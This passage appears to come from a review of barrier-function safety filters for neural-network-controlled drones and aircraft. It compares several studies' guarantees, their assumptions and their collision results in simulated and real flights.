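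The one designed worst case weakens the barrier condition most at each instant, but another sequence of disturbances might bring the aircraft closer to the obstacle over a whole flight. The constraint's guarantee doesn't depend on having found that sequence. However, the guarantee is an open-loop statement about one command. The proof that the aircraft never hits the sphere assumes continuous correction, but the simulation corrected the command every 0.02 seconds. The argument that an allowed command always exists also assumes unlimited acceleration, which no real aircraft can provide.

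*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar layer to a simulated drone with a 32-beam lidar. A planner lays overlapping cells along the route through a mapped maze, and each cell limits the drone's position and speed together. At every time step, the accelerations that keep the drone inside its current cell form an ellipse. The layer starts at the centre of this ellipse and takes ten small steps towards the network's command, using a step-size rule that keeps it inside the ellipse.

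In 72 narrow mazes, a policy trained on a small data set without the layer hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. With the layer added to the same network, no flights hit a wall, but fewer reached the goal. An untrained network hit a wall in every flight without the layer. With the layer, it never hit a wall, but it never reached the goal either.

The guarantee covers motion without wind. In tests with a gust, some drones left the planned cell even though every commanded acceleration stayed within the allowed ellipse.

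### When the barrier itself is learned

A barrier function can be hard to design or slow to compute, so some researchers approximate it with a neural network. The proof then applies to the filter only if the approximation meets the same conditions.

*A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (Barthel Sorensen, Black and colleagues, 2026) measures safety in seconds instead of metres. It uses the time another aircraft would need to reach the ownship if it chased as hard as it could while the ownship flew straight. The barrier is this time minus a chosen minimum. The paper proves that a filter based on a valid barrier keeps the time above the minimum as long as an allowed command exists.

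Calculating the exact time is too slow for flight, so Barthel Sorensen and colleagues replaced the best possible pursuer with one that follows a fixed steering rule, then trained a network to predict how long that pursuer would take. When the true time was under 30 seconds, the average error was less than 1.5 seconds. The network usually underestimated the time, which is the safer direction, but sometimes overestimated it. The researchers state that the guarantee therefore does not carry over to the learned barrier. They suggest training the network never to overestimate, but that would need its own proof over the whole range of inputs, and the guarantee would still cover only the assumed pursuer.

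They simulated eight aircraft flying between waypoints for 50,000 seconds, first alone and then with three pursuers trying to hit them.

| | No barrier | Distance barrier | Learned time barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 seconds, no pursuers | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 |
| Collisions per 100 seconds, slower pursuers | 5.10 | 0.240 | 0.100 |
| Collisions per 100 seconds, faster pursuers | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 |
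| Waypoints per aircraft per 100 seconds, no pursuers | 2.19 | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| Waypoints per aircraft per 100 seconds, slower pursuers | 2.19 | 1.31 | 2.41 |
| Waypoints per aircraft per 100 seconds, faster pursuers | 2.19 | 0.66 | 1.27 |

The learned barrier had fewer collisions than the distance barrier and allowed more progress in all three settings, but it did not make the aircraft safe. With faster pursuers, the aircraft still collided about every 39 seconds, though escape may have been impossible in some of these encounters.

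Bhave and Khound's function for recognising dangerous starts is also a learned barrier. They train one network on the drone's motion relative to a single obstacle and apply it separately to each obstacle in a new map. A condition proved for one obstacle then holds for any number of them, which greatly reduces the number of obstacle layouts that need checking. This works only if the relative measurements include everything that affects how they change. For example, a simulated planar aircraft cannot brake as hard when it approaches an obstacle from below, because it can only reduce thrust and let gravity slow it. A barrier that left out the obstacle's direction led to 16 collisions in 65 recoverable approaches from below, compared with five for a barrier that included it.

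For the quadrotor, Bhave and Khound checked the barrier condition only at sampled states. It held in 99.98% of the general sample near the boundary and in 99.1% of the states without rotation. Their guarantee holds only while the drone stays within the range of states they checked and a single command can satisfy the conditions for all obstacles at once.

The tested controller therefore also checked each command by simulating it for one time step. One version of the check then simulated 26 steps of braking. If the result looked unsafe, the controller tried other commands or braked. In 576 flights from rest, the quadrotor had no collisions with either version of the check and five without the check. The check was not sufficient by itself. With the barrier removed, the quadrotor had 10 collisions in 288 flights with simulated braking and 23 without it. Neither the barrier nor the check has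 a proof that covers the complete controller, so the evidence for the combination is still a test on 48 maps.

### What the tests still have to cover

Kondo and colleagues' planner, SANDO, provides a useful comparison because it plans without a neural network but still needs several assumptions. It enlarges each moving obstacle by the distance it could travel by each future moment, then finds a path that stays outside all the enlarged obstacles. They prove that this path is free of collisions until its end if five conditions hold:

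1. Obstacles never exceed a known speed.
2. The error in each obstacle's measured position stays within a known limit.
3. The drone does not underestimate an obstacle's size.
4. The drone follows the planned path exactly.
5. Any moving obstacle that the drone is not tracking is in space it has not yet observed.

The last condition is needed only to protect against untracked obstacles. In practice, the allowance for position error can also cover small errors in size and path following.

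Detection is a serious weakness because a planner or filter cannot avoid an obstacle that is missing from its data. In one of SANDO's real flights, the drone began tracking a moving obstacle only 1.2 seconds before their closest approach. Over the next 2.5 seconds, 78% of its attempts to find a new path failed, compared with 6.6% during the rest of the flight. The drone avoided a collision, but late detection was the main cause of collisions in simulations where SANDO relied on its own sensors.

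The disturbance limits determine which surroundings the proof covers. In the real flights with moving obstacles, SANDO assumed a top obstacle speed of 0.6 metres per second, slightly faster than the wheeled robots in the test. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would move 2.8 metres in two seconds, while the planner would allow for only 1.2 metres. Raising the limit would account for pedestrians but leave less free space, and in a crowded room there might be no path left.

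An inaccurate vehicle model can also make a filter unsafe. For example, a filter that assumes instant acceleration may accept a command that the motors carry out too late. SANDO's 0.3-metre allowance must cover the combined errors in position, size and path following, so testing each error separately against 0.3 metres could miss a dangerous combination.

Finally, a safe command has to exist at every step. SANDO's proof covers only the current path and does not guarantee that the drone will find another. If the drone finds none, it hovers at the end of the path, where a moving obstacle may hit it. In 185 of Bhave and Khound's fast starts, braking could not prevent a collision, but the hand-designed barrier with setting 4 avoided one in 53 of those, probably by steering around the obstacle. A failed backup therefore does not always mean there was no escape, and a drone whose only backup is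 braking would have fewer safe options than its motors allow.

Engineers can test all of these conditions in the same simulated or instrumented flights by counting a flight as failed if it breaks any of them. If many independent flights break none, the zero-failure bound limits how often later flights from the same distribution will break one. The proof then rules out collisions in flights that meet every condition, provided it covers the controller as built. Replacing the network does not invalidate the proof, but it may change how often the conditions fail, because a new network might fly the drone faster or approach obstacles from angles where the sensors detect them later.

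### The cost of caution

A filter can prevent collisions by stopping the drone from flying at all, so its success also depends on how much useful flying it prevents. Findeisen and colleagues' layer corrected about two-fifths of the commands even when the policy had been trained on the full training set. Many of these corrections were probably unnecessary, because leaving the allowed ellipse does not always lead to a collision.

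Training the network with the filter in place can reduce this loss of performance. With 10,000 training examples, Findeisen and colleagues' policy reached the goal in 102 of 108 flights when trained with the filter, but in only 60 when the filter was added afterwards. In one of the failed flights, the drone stopped at a bend because the filter kept reducing its command to zero. The advantage disappeared with the full training set, where 96 flights reached the goal after training with the filter and 102 when it was added afterwards. In Oh and colleagues' simulation, training with the filter reduced a cost that combines distance from the goal, speed and effort by 14% compared with adding a filter to a finished network.

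Unnecessary corrections can also cause collisions, as the avoidance rules did in Callari and colleagues' simulations. A filter that keeps a drone clear of one intruder may turn it towards an undetected second one.
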